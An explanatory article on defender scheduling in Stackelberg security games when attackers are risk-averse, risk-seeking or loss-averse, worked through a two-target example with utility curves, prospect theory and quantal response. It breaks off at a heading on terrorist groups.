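# Planning a defence against attackers who care about risk in Stackelberg security games

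## Security games and attackers who care about risk

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has more places to protect than guards, and an attacker, who studies the guards' habits and then chooses where to strike. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm moves before its rival. Researchers have applied the model to real security problems since about 2006, starting with Los Angeles International Airport. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists later uses with air marshals, coast guard patrols and wildlife rangers.

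Most of this work assumes that the attacker weights his possible gains and losses at each target by their probabilities and strikes where the average is highest. (By convention, the defender is "she" and the attacker is "he".) Real attackers may also care about risk. A terrorist group with the means for one operation may prefer a modest attack that will probably work to a spectacular one that will probably fail, even when the two have the same average payoff. A defender who ignores this can choose a very bad schedule, even in a game with only two targets and one guard.

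### Targets, guards and payoffs

The game has n targets and m guards, with m smaller than n. A target might be an airport terminal, a flight or a stretch of forest, and a guard is anything that protects one, such as a dog team, a marshal or a checkpoint. The defender moves first by committing to a randomised schedule, which assigns a probability to each possible way of posting the guards. The attacker learns these probabilities by surveillance, then picks one target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

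Listing every possible posting quickly becomes impractical. In *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, Jain, Pita and colleagues (2009) calculated that ten guards can be posted to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways. They avoided listing them all by noticing that the schedule affects the players' results only through the probability that the attacked target has a guard. That probability is the target's coverage, written cᵢ for target i. Coverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most m, the number of guards, and Jain and colleagues proved that the defender can turn any coverages that meet these conditions into an actual schedule. With one guard, for example, coverages of 0.4 and 0.6 mean that the guard stands at target 1 on a random four days in ten and at target 2 on the rest. The result can fail when a single shift covers several targets. A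 guard whose only permitted shifts are "targets 1 and 2" and "targets 2 and 3" cannot give half coverage to targets 1 and 3 without also covering target 2.

Each target carries four payoffs, one for each player when the target has a guard and one for each when it does not. The defender always prefers the attacked target to have a guard, and the attacker always prefers it not to. Beyond that, the two sets of numbers need not mirror each other. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that the cost of mounting an attack and its propaganda value can matter a good deal to the attacker and hardly at all to the defender. If a(i, covered) and a(i, uncovered) are the attacker's payoffs at target i, and d(i, covered) and d(i, uncovered) the defender's, then their average payoffs from an attack there are

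A(i) = cᵢ × a(i, covered) + (1 − cᵢ) × a(i, uncovered)

D(i) = cᵢ × d(i, covered) + (1 − cᵢ) × d(i, uncovered)

The example comes from *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015). It has one guard and two targets. The table has −10 where the original has x.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
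|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −10 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

An unguarded attack on target 1 hurts the defender much more than one on target 2, but the attacker gains less from it. The formulas give the attacker an expected payoff of 1 − 2c₁ at target 1 and 2 − 3c₂ at target 2. The defender's expected payoff is 11c₁ − 10 at target 1 and 2c₂ − 1 at target 2.

If the defender posts the guard permanently at target 1, the attacker sees this and attacks target 2, so he gets 2 and she gets −1. If she posts the guard permanently at target 2, he attacks target 1 and she gets −10. If she instead assigns the guard to either target at random with equal probability, the attacker averages 0 at target 1 and 0.5 at target 2. He therefore attacks target 2, where the defender averages 0. This is better for her than either fixed posting and requires no extra guards.

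Announcing the schedule does not hurt the defender if the schedule is random. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives a small game in which the leader earns 1 if both players move at once, 2 if she can announce a fixed action beforehand, and nearly 2.5 if she can announce a mixture close to half and half. A leader who can commit to a mixture never does worse in equilibrium than one who cannot commit. Committing to a fixed action may be much worse than not committing, since a player who announces "rock" in rock, paper, scissors will lose to paper.

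Attackers may not study the defender's schedule before they act, since surveillance costs money and undercover officers are hard to count. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that this often makes no difference to the defender's choice of schedule. If every part of a permitted shift is itself a permitted shift, her best schedule to announce is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who moves at the same time without observing it. Their proof assumes that the attacker maximises his average payoff.

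### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

A risk-neutral attacker maximises his average payoff. The standard solution against him is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender picks the coverage that gives her the highest average payoff, given how he will respond. He attacks the target with the highest A(i) under that coverage, and if several targets tie, he chooses the one that is best for the defender.

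To compute the optimal coverage, the defender takes each target in turn, finds the best coverage that makes the attacker willing to attack it, and then keeps the best of these results. Each search is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknown coverages, and computers solve such problems quickly.

In the example, the defender solves one program for each target. To steer the attacker to target 2, she maximises 2c₂ − 1 subject to 2 − 3c₂ ≥ 1 − 2c₁ and c₁ + c₂ ≤ 1. She wants as much coverage on target 2 as possible without driving him away. When she uses the guard fully, c₁ = 1 − c₂ and the first constraint becomes c₂ ≤ 0.6, so the best coverage is (0.4, 0.6). The attacker then averages 0.2 at either target, and the defender averages 0.2 from an attack on target 2. To steer him to target 1, she maximises 11c₁ − 10 subject to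 the reverse inequality, which limits c₁ to 0.4 and leaves her with −5.6, so she steers him to target 2.

The same search fits into a single problem if one adds variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes it a mixed-integer program. Jain and colleagues' version, ERASER, has such a variable qᵢ for each target, and exactly one of them equals 1, marking the target under attack. With v for the defender's result, k for the attacker's best average and M for some very large number, the program maximises v subject to the limits on coverage and to two further conditions for every target:

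v ≤ D(i) + (1 − qᵢ) × M

0 ≤ k − A(i) ≤ (1 − qᵢ) × M

At the marked target the terms with M are zero, so the defender's result cannot exceed D(i) and the attacker's average must equal k. At every other target M is so large that the upper limits have no effect, but the lower limit, k ≥ A(i), still ensures that no other target offers the attacker more than k. The marked target is therefore the attacker's best choice.

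Without the rule about ties, which seems optimistic, the problem has no exact solution. At a coverage of (0.41, 0.59) the attacker strictly prefers target 2 and the defender averages 0.18. At (0.401, 0.599) she averages 0.198. She can get as close to 0.2 as she likes, but she reaches it only at the tie. Against a risk-neutral attacker the rule is therefore nearly harmless, because a tiny shift of coverage is enough to make him strictly prefer the target that the rule assumes he attacks.

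To solve these programs the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, and she may not. A much more cautious choice is the maximin coverage, which is best if he always attacks whichever target is worst for her. Here it makes 11c₁ − 10 equal to 2c₂ − 1, which gives coverages of 11/13 and 2/13, or about (0.85, 0.15), and the defender averages about −0.69 wherever he strikes. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker's payoffs are, but the coverage is wasteful against a risk-neutral attacker. He would average −0.69 at target 1 and 1.54 at target 2, so the guard spends more days at target 1 than are needed to deter him from attacking it.

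### From payoffs to utility

To describe an attacker who cares about more than the average, economists pass his payoffs through a curve, the utility function, and assume that he maximises the average of what comes out. The curve always rises, because he prefers more to less. If it is a straight line he is risk-neutral. If it is concave, so that each extra unit of payoff adds less than the one before, he is risk-averse. If it is convex, with each extra unit adding more, he is risk-seeking. (Qian and colleagues call the raw payoffs "utilities" and the outputs of the curve "mapped utilities", which can confuse a reader who comes to their paper from economics.)

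Choices between certain payoffs cannot reveal this curve, because any attacker whose curve rises will take a sure 2 over a sure 1 or a sure −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method that can, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person chooses between a sure payoff and a gamble, and the odds are adjusted until the person is indifferent. Suppose the attacker can have a sure 1 or a gamble that pays 2 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. A risk-neutral attacker is indifferent when the gamble succeeds two times in three, since its average payoff is then exactly 1. An attacker whose curve is linear up to a payoff of 1 and half as steep above it values a payoff of 2 at only 1.5, so he is indifferent when the gamble succeeds four times in five. The gap between two thirds and four fifths measures the bend in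 his curve. Multiplying all his utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, would change none of his choices, so Qian and colleagues can set the utility of a zero payoff to zero without loss of generality.

Risk aversion can also be defined without utility curves, as a dislike of any change to a gamble that moves its outcomes further apart while keeping their average the same. The two definitions are equivalent for someone who maximises average utility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a reason not to treat them as one idea. Two coffee drinkers might both prefer one cup for certain to a coin-flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. A concave utility curve describes both in the same way. This difference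 in motive matters less to a defender than to a philosopher, because she needs to predict the attacker's choice and can usually ignore his reasons for it. It starts to matter when no utility curve fits his choices.

### How the equilibrium coverage fails

The attacker with the bent curve attacks target 1 when he faces the equilibrium coverage of (0.4, 0.6). An attack on target 1 fails with probability 0.4 and succeeds with probability 0.6, so its average utility is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. An attack on target 2 fails with probability 0.6, and a success there is now worth 1.5, so its average utility is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. The defender expected an average of 0.2 but gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−10) = −5.6.

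The size of the bend in the attacker's utility curve hardly matters at this coverage. Replacing target 1's good outcome, a payoff of 1, with a gamble that pays 2 with probability two thirds and −1 with probability one third leaves the average payoff unchanged. The attacker then gets 2 in 40 per cent of cases and −1 in 60 per cent, which are the odds he faces at target 2. Target 2 therefore has the same average payoff as target 1 but more risk, so every attacker whose curve bends downward anywhere between −1 and 2 prefers target 1, even if the bend is only one per cent. A risk-seeking attacker chooses target 2 and gives the defender the 0.2 she expected.

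Making a successful attack on target 1 worse for the defender does not change the equilibrium coverage, which stays at (0.4, 0.6) because the attacker's payoffs, and therefore both programs' constraints, are unchanged. If her payoff from such an attack falls from −10 to −100, she loses 59.6 on average against the risk-averse attacker. If it falls to −1,000, she loses 599.6. If she had always guarded target 1, he would have attacked target 2 and she would have lost 1. Qian and colleagues constructed the example to show that the loss from ignoring risk aversion, measured against this crude alternative, has no upper limit.

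One might hope that the usual small shift of coverage, the one that settles ties, would rescue her here too. Against a very slightly risk-averse attacker it does. Against the one whose slope halves, she has to raise the coverage of target 1 from 0.4 to above 4/9 before he prefers target 2 again, and she cannot know how far to go unless she knows his curve. (The even split keeps every risk-averse attacker at target 2, as it happens, and costs her only 0.2.)

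Ties like the one in this example are nearly the norm. Jain and colleagues' fastest algorithm spreads coverage so that the attacker is indifferent among as many targets as possible. This is sound under the friendly tie-breaking rule, because adding a target to the tie can never hurt the defender. But once the attacker considers how much outcomes vary as well as their average, each added target is another one he might prefer to attack.

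The textbook example in Sinha and colleagues' survey shows the same weakness, but here a risk-seeking attacker causes the damage. The example has four targets and two guards, and the equilibrium coverages are one half, one third, one half and two thirds. At those coverages the attacker's average payoff is 0 at every target. The defender averages −0.5 if he attacks target 1 and about −4.7 if he attacks target 4, and the equilibrium assumes he picks target 1. A risk-averse attacker also picks target 1, because its payoffs of −1 and 1 have the narrowest spread. A risk-seeking attacker picks target 4, where the payoffs are −5 and 10, and the defender's average loss is more than nine times what she planned for. Which risk attitude hurts the defender depends on which targets carry her worst losses.

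### Whose risk?

Three different things go by the name of risk in this literature, and papers with similar titles may be about any of them.

The attacker's attitude to risk is the curvature of his utility function, and it made the schedule above fail. It is part of his preferences, whether or not the defender knows it. If she knew it perfectly, she could replace his payoffs with his utilities in the linear programs and solve them as before.

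The defender may also care about risk. In all the calculations so far she cares only about her average payoff, so one disaster in a hundred attacks is acceptable if the other ninety-nine go well. An airport authority might reasonably give up some of its average payoff to make the worst outcomes rarer. This changes the quantity the defender maximises but not how the attacker reasons. Chicoisne and Ordóñez have studied a risk-averse defender facing an attacker who usually chooses the better target.

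The defender's uncertainty about the attacker is a lack of knowledge rather than an attitude to risk. Qian (2015), in *To Handle, to Learn and to Manipulate the Attacker's (Uncertain) Payoffs*, separates two sources of it: she may not know how much he values the targets, or she may not know his attitude to risk. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, makes a related distinction. Most earlier work on uncertainty in these games concerns a leader who has imperfect knowledge of the payoffs or of how the follower behaves. In Sinha's model, the payoffs remain random even when both players know the game completely, because they depend on unpredictable conditions such as the weather, and each player evaluates that randomness according to his or her own attitude to risk.

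In the model of Qian and colleagues, the attacker's attitude to risk applies to the chance of meeting a guard. Sinha's attacker first averages over where the guard might be, and his attitude to risk applies only to uncertainty in the environment. The payoffs in the two-target example are fixed, so Sinha's attacker would behave like a risk-neutral one, and coverage of (0.4, 0.6) would leave him indifferent between the targets.

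A defender who treats an unknown attitude to risk as a case of unknown payoffs, and lets each payoff vary within a range, can end up guarding against attacks that no attitude to risk could produce. Qian and colleagues give an example with two targets, each with coverage of one half. The first gives the attacker a payoff of 1 for success and −2 for failure, and the second gives 2 and −1. The second target is better in both outcomes at the same odds, so anyone who prefers more to less attacks it, whatever his attitude to risk. If every payoff can vary by 1 in either direction, independently of the others, the first target becomes a possible choice too. A change in attitude to risk could not have this effect, because the same utility function applies to all the payoffs and preserves their order.

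## Choosing a model of how the attacker treats risk

A defender who wants to account for the attacker's attitude to risk must first specify what that attitude might be. She can assume only that his utility function is concave, or she can adopt a psychological theory with several fitted parameters. A more detailed model predicts his choice more precisely, but she loses more if it is wrong. Some models of human attackers describe no attitude to risk, and a defender who mistakes one of these for a model of risk aversion can guard the wrong target.

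According to Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller's *In the Opponent's Shoes*, counterterrorism models typically assume that attackers maximise expected utility, care about consequences such as damage and cost, and judge probabilities without bias. A model with a curved utility function keeps all three assumptions. Prospect theory drops the assumption that attackers judge probabilities without bias, and quantal response drops the assumption that they maximise expected utility.

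### Utility curves

Qian and colleagues assume only that the attacker is not risk-seeking, and the defender needs no other information about his attitude. Infinitely many curves fit this description, but the attacker's choice depends only on a curve's values at the payoffs that occur in the game. In the two-target example these are −1, 1 and 2. With zero added, where the utility is 0, a curve comes down to three slopes: s₁ from −1 to 0, s₂ from 0 to 1, and s₃ from 1 to 2. Concavity means that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃. The average utility of an attack is then

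target 1: (1 − c₁) × s₂ − c₁ × s₁

target 2: (1 − c₂) × (s₂ + s₃) − c₂ × s₁

Subtracting one from the other, the attacker prefers target 1 when

(c₂ − c₁) × (s₁ + s₂) > (1 − c₂) × s₃

At the equilibrium coverage of (0.4, 0.6), this holds whenever s₃ is less than the average of s₁ and s₂, so even a slight downward bend makes the attacker choose target 1.

The weakness of such a broad assumption is that it includes some very odd attackers. If the defender moves to (0.49, 0.51), target 1 attracts only an attacker whose utility curve is, on average, more than twelve times as steep between −1 and 1 as between 1 and 2. Such an attacker places almost no extra value on a bigger success, but a defender who wants a guarantee against every concave curve has to plan for him too.

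She can narrow the field with a curve that has a single parameter, a:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / a

A positive a gives a risk-averse attacker and a negative a a risk-seeking one, and as a approaches zero the curve becomes a straight line. With a = 1, each extra unit of payoff adds about 37 per cent as much utility as the unit before. Payoffs of −1, 1 and 2 then have utilities of −1.72, 0.63 and 0.86. At the equilibrium coverage,

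target 1: 0.4 × (−1.72) + 0.6 × 0.63 = −0.31

target 2: 0.6 × (−1.72) + 0.4 × 0.86 = −0.69

so he attacks target 1 and the defender averages −5.6. To bring him back to target 2 she has to raise the coverage of target 1 to about 0.476. For a very large a she would need almost 0.5. Overestimating a is therefore cheap in this game, since going all the way to an even split lowers her average from 0.2 to 0, while underestimating it can cost her more than 5.

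Adding the same amount to every payoff changes none of this attacker's choices, so the analyst can put the zero anywhere. The unit does matter. If the analyst switches to units a tenth of the size, so that the payoffs become −10, 10 and 20, then a has to fall from 1 to 0.1 to describe the same person. The analyst therefore has to match the payoff scales of two games before using a value of a estimated in one for the other. The curve also implies the same attitude to risk at every payoff, so it cannot describe someone who is cautious about gains and reckless about losses.

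In the still simpler mean-variance model from finance, the attacker scores each target as its average payoff minus k/2 times the variance, where k measures how much he dislikes variance. The variance of an attack's payoff is cᵢ × (1 − cᵢ) times the square of the gap between the target's two payoffs, which gives 0.96 at target 1 and 2.16 at target 2. Both targets average 0.2, so he prefers target 1 for any positive k. With k = 1 the scores are −0.28 and −0.88.

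However, variance penalizes outcomes that are better than average as well as those that are worse, so the model can give unreasonable preferences. If target 2 always has a guard, an attack there has a payoff and a score of −1. If the guard is absent one day in ten, the average payoff rises to −0.7, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.81 and the score falls to about −1.1. The attacker therefore prefers certain capture to a one-in-ten chance of success, even though the worst outcome is the same. No increasing utility function can produce that preference. This is a good reason to treat the mean-variance model as a rough approximation and to distrust it when the payoffs are far apart.

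All these methods expect raw payoffs, which the analyst may not have. If she got her numbers by asking experts which gambles a terrorist would accept, she already has utilities, because the answers reflect his attitude to risk. Numbers based on money or casualties don't yet reflect it. The two are easy to confuse because papers on security games often call raw payoffs utilities. If the attacker's numbers in the example are already utilities, he is indifferent at (0.4, 0.6), and the equilibrium coverage is correct. A defender who still applies the curve with a = 1 counts his attitude to risk twice. She moves to about (0.476, 0.524), and her average payoff drops from 0.2 to 0.05.

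### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, argued that expected utility describes people's actual choices badly, and proposed an alternative that differs in three ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their present position. They weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. They also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory to handle any number of outcomes and to let people weigh probabilities differently for gains and losses.

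For a payoff x, measured from the reference point, the value function is

V(x) = x^α if x is zero or more, and −θ × (−x)^β if x is negative

and the weight that a person gives to a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

An attack either succeeds or fails, so the attacker's valuation of a target, called its prospect, is the weight of cᵢ times the value of failing plus the weight of 1 − cᵢ times the value of succeeding. The usual parameters are 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for θ, and a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a one-in-twenty chance of success gets a weight of about 13 per cent, so an attacker may find a heavily guarded target more tempting than he should.

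In the two-target example, with the reference point at zero, payoffs of −1, 1 and 2 have values of −2.25, 1 and 1.84. At the equilibrium coverage,

target 1: 0.392 × (−2.25) + 0.474 × 1 = −0.41

target 2: 0.518 × (−2.25) + 0.370 × 1.84 = −0.48

The attacker again chooses target 1, but by a far smaller margin than with the one-parameter curve, and modest changes reverse the result. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, estimated the parameters from 80 people who each played 35 online security games. The best of the roughly 320,000 combinations they tried was α = 1, β = 0.6, θ = 2.2 and γ = 0.6. The table compares the usual parameters with their estimate and two other variations, all at a coverage of (0.4, 0.6).

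| Version of prospect theory | Target 1 | Target 2 | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual parameters | −0.41 | −0.48 | Target 1 |
| Usual, but losses weigh no more than gains (θ = 1) | 0.08 | 0.16 | Target 2 |
| Parameters estimated by Yang and colleagues | −0.34 | −0.30 | Target 2 |
| Usual, but with the reference point at −1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | Target 2 |

The attacker chooses target 1 because of loss aversion. An attack there fails less often, but with the other parameters at their usual values, he chooses it only if losses weigh at least 1.64 times as much as gains. The attacker in the last row expects to be captured and counts anything better as a gain. He has no losses to fear, so he chooses target 2 for its larger prize. An attacker who counts anything below 2 as a loss also chooses target 2, because in prospect theory people take risks to avoid a loss.

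The reference point matters as much as any payoff, and the defender cannot observe it. Yang and colleagues set it at zero, which is natural in a game where players win or lose points. For a terrorist group, it might be the current situation, the success of its last attack or the expectations of its supporters. A defender who picks zero because the payoff table uses it is still making an assumption about the attacker's state of mind.

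Prospect theory did poorly in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Players saw each gate's coverage, reward and penalty, then chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. At least 80 people played each game, and each point was worth one cent. The researchers computed defences against several models of the attacker and compared the defender's average results. The three defences based on quantal response beat the one based on prospect theory with the usual parameters in all seven sets of payoffs. Prospect theory correctly predicted a player's choice of gate about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the assumption that players maximise their average payoff and 12.5 per cent for a random guess. Stakes of a few cents may not bring out the fear of loss that the theory describes, but the results give a defender little reason to prefer it to simpler models.

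In a later experiment, reported in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Abbasi, Short and colleagues had players collect rewards at metro stations that officers patrolled. They compared ten models of the players' choices, and those that combined prospect theory with a refined version of quantal response did best. But players gave too little weight to small probabilities and too much to large ones, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. Players who met an officer gained nothing but were not penalised, so the game offered little scope for loss aversion.

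### Noisy choice

Quantal response, which outperformed prospect theory in Yang and colleagues' experiments, concerns mistakes. The attacker usually chooses better targets but sometimes chooses worse ones, and he makes costly errors less often than cheap ones. If A(i) is his average payoff at target i, he attacks it with probability

qᵢ = e^(λ × A(i)) / (e^(λ × A(1)) + … + e^(λ × A(n)))

With λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always picking the best target. The defender has to estimate only λ. Yang and colleagues estimated it at 0.55 from their own players and 0.76 from an earlier group.

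The formula contains only average payoffs, so the spread of outcomes doesn't affect the attacker's choice. At the equilibrium coverage, where both targets average 0.2 for him, he attacks each half the time whatever λ is, and the defender averages −2.7. The same record of attacks could come from a population in which half the attackers are slightly risk-averse and half slightly risk-seeking, or from a single risk-neutral attacker who chooses at random between two equally good options. An analyst therefore can't infer from the attacks on target 1 alone that some attackers are risk-averse.

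These explanations call for different defences. If attitudes to risk are responsible, an even split of the guard solves the problem, because target 2 then differs from target 1 only in having the larger prize. If the attacker is instead noisy, with λ = 0.76, he still hits target 1 about 41 per cent of the time under the even split, and the defender's average payoff is −1.8. Against him she should guard target 1 on about 85 per cent of days, which is close to the maximin coverage and raises her average to −0.69.

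A researcher can tell noise from risk attitude by offering a choice in which one target is better in every respect. No attitude to risk can lead anyone to pick the worse target, so whoever picks it has made an error or has a motive that the payoffs leave out. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, included two such games in their experiments and discarded the results of players who failed them. This is a sensible way to remove people who click at random, but it also removes some of the clearest evidence of noise.

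Nguyen and colleagues' main contribution was to replace the average payoff in the formula with a subjective utility, a weighted sum of what the player sees on the screen:

S(i) = w₁ × cᵢ + w₂ × a(i, uncovered) + w₃ × a(i, covered)

The weights estimated from 33 people playing ten games were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. On 100 other sets of payoffs, the predicted distribution of choices agreed with the observed one, by a standard statistical test, in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs to the weighted sum lowered agreement to 44 per cent.

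The weighted-sum formula is a strange description of how attackers reason, because a reward still adds to a target's appeal when the coverage is 1 and no attacker can collect it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may rely on simple rules of thumb, and a weighted sum is a reasonable approximation of one.

Qian and colleagues call models of this family orthogonal to risk aversion, meaning that they deal with a separate matter. That is true of plain quantal response but harder to accept for the subjective version, where ten percentage points of extra coverage cancel out almost three points of reward. Applied to the equilibrium coverage, the estimated weights send about 83 per cent of attacks to target 1, although both targets have the same average payoff. The exact figure means little, because Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights in games with payoffs between −10 and 10. The players'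 strong dislike of coverage may be risk aversion, a rule of thumb or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the weights. A defender who combined them with a concave curve would probably count the same caution twice.

### Unknown probabilities

In every model so far, the attacker knows the coverage of each target. A real attacker may have watched an airport's front entrance for a month but never seen the cargo gate. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, whereas risk aversion concerns the spread of outcomes when the probabilities are known.

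*Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (Carney, Hans and colleagues, 2025) illustrates ambiguity aversion with an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain this, because someone who thought the second urn held few red balls should prefer it when betting on black. The paper's equivalent for hackers is a choice between attacking a standard, well-documented program and attacking a custom one whose defences nobody outside has seen.

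In the simplest formal version, the attacker judges each target by the worst coverage probability he considers possible. Suppose a risk-neutral attacker knows that target 1 has a coverage of 0.4 but knows only that target 2's lies between 0.5 and 0.7. At worst, target 2 gives him 2 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.1, so he attacks target 1, where he knows his average payoff is 0.2. If he is instead unsure about target 1, and puts its coverage between 0.3 and 0.5, its worst average payoff is 0 and he attacks target 2. To use this model, the defender needs to know what the attacker has observed at each target, which she rarely would. She has some influence over what he observes, though, since she can make one schedule harder to watch than another.

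It is unclear whether ambiguity aversion matters much to attackers. Carney and colleagues looked for it in 1,583 observations from 29 people attacking a simulated company network, and a model of loss aversion explained more of the behaviour. They suspect this is because participants lost little when an attempt failed, and they call the work preliminary.

### When the attacker can stay at home

The attacker in the two-target example has to attack something. A real one can decide that no target is worth the risk, and his attitude to risk then affects whether there is an attack as well as where. Suppose that staying at home pays him 0, which has a utility of 0. He stays there if every target has a negative or zero average utility:

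cᵢ × u(a(i, covered)) + (1 − cᵢ) × u(a(i, uncovered)) ≤ 0

Rearranging gives the coverage that deters an attack on target i:

cᵢ ≥ u(a(i, uncovered)) / (u(a(i, uncovered)) − u(a(i, covered)))

For a risk-neutral attacker the utilities are the payoffs themselves, so target 1 needs 1/2 of a guard and target 2 needs 2/3. The total is 1.17, but the defender has only one guard. With a = 1, target 1 needs 0.63 / (0.63 + 1.72) = 0.27 and target 2 needs 0.86 / (0.86 + 1.72) = 0.33, so she can deter him with 0.40 of a guard to spare. The table also gives figures for other attackers. The "halved slope" attacker has a utility curve that is half as steep above a payoff of 1.

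| Attacker | Target 1 | Target 2 | Guards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, a = −1 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.64 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Risk-averse, halved slope | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Risk-averse, a = 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Risk-averse, a = 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Prospect theory, usual parameters | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Coverage that deters a risk-neutral attacker also deters every risk-averse one. A risk-averse attacker's utility curve is concave, and if it passes through the origin, it never rises above its tangent there. So if an attack has an average payoff of zero or less, its average utility is also zero or less. No coverage below 1 deters every risk-seeking attacker, because some convex utility curve always makes an attack worthwhile.

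If the attacker can stay at home, the equilibrium coverage of (0.4, 0.6) deters the attacker with a = 1, because attacking either target gives him a negative utility. Attackers who are only slightly risk-averse remain a threat. Target 1 still appeals to anyone with an a between 0 and about 0.4, and to the attacker with the halved slope, and the defender loses an average of 5.6 when any of them attacks. With one guard she can deter everyone whose a is above 0.28, but only by changing the coverage to about (0.43, 0.57).

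Whether she wants to deter him depends on how she values a day without an attack. In the example, a foiled attack is worth 1 to her. Suppose a day without an attack is worth 0. Against a risk-neutral attacker, she averages 0.2 at the equilibrium coverage, where he attacks, so she is slightly better off than with no attack. Against the attacker with a = 1, deterrence is clearly better, because he would attack target 2 only if its coverage were below 0.33, and she would then average less than −0.33.

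A more risk-averse attacker is always easier to deter if his utility function is fixed and staying at home gives him a certain 0. Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier argued that a less risk-averse attacker is more likely to attack, but preliminary results from a later project of Zhuang's suggest that this can fail once a model includes initial wealth, loss aversion and optimism. *Modeling Attacker-Defender Games with Risk Preferences*, a project summary from the research centre CREATE at the University of Southern California, reports these results.

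The two-target example shows one way it could fail. If the prospect-theory attacker's reference point moves from 0 to 1, staying at home feels like losing 1, and an attack offers a chance to get it back. The coverage needed to deter him rises from 0.21 and 0.40 to about 0.64 and 0.74, which together are more than one guard can provide, even though his loss aversion is unchanged.

Some models describe protection as spending rather than as guards. The defender chooses how much to spend, and the attacker may choose how hard to try. In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), the attacker gives up once the defender's security effort reaches a threshold at each vulnerable facility, so she has no reason to spend more. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) introduces a similar "Price of Deterrence" for computer systems, which is the defensive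 effort at which the attacker would achieve fewer than one successful breach on average, even if he spent as much as the potential gain could justify. A risk-neutral attacker then stays away. A risk-averse one would presumably give up sooner, because an attack near this threshold is a gamble with little expected profit, and a risk-seeking one might carry on beyond it.

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, found that extra defensive spending can lead an attacker to try harder. The attacker's attitude to risk also affects his effort. In the model of *On the adoption of new technology to enhance counterterrorism measures* (2022), a risk-seeking attacker generally puts more effort into an attack.

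Payyappalli, Zhuang and Jose (2017), in *Deterrence and Risk Preferences in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games with Continuous Efforts*, model a game in which the defender moves first and can invest any amount, possibly enough to deter an attack, and both players may be risk-averse or risk-seeking. They derive how each player's risk preferences change the defender's best level of investment and the level that deters an attack. They also test how sensitive the results are to the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's preferences, and identify specific scenarios in which she does better with a model that includes risk preferences than with a risk-neutral one.

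The two-target example suggests where such scenarios arise. Suppose the defender could hire fractions of a guard and wanted to prevent all attacks. Using a risk-neutral model, she would hire 1.17 guards. That is almost twice as much protection as she needs against the attacker with a = 1, but too little against the one with a = −1, who would attack target 2 anyway. If the attacker is nearly risk-neutral, a model that includes his attitude to risk gives nearly the same number of guards, so she gains almost nothing from the extra detail.

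Zhang, Zhuang and Jose (2017), in *The Role of Risk Preferences in a Multi-target Defender-Attacker Resource Allocation Game*, also found that treating the attacker as risk-neutral leads to significantly higher expected damage, especially when he is risk-seeking. In their model, the more risk-seeking the attacker is, the more protection the defender should give to the target he values highly.

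## What is known about real attackers' attitudes to risk

A defender who has chosen one of these models still needs to know whether her attacker avoids or seeks risk, and how strongly. Researchers can rarely find out by offering attackers gambles, because terrorists and thieves seldom take part in experiments. Instead, they have inferred attitudes from records of attacks and arrests, or paid volunteers to play the attacker. The records show which attacks people made, but not which ones they rejected or what odds they thought they faced. The results often conflict, and several are consistent with almost any attitude to risk.

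### Terrorist groups

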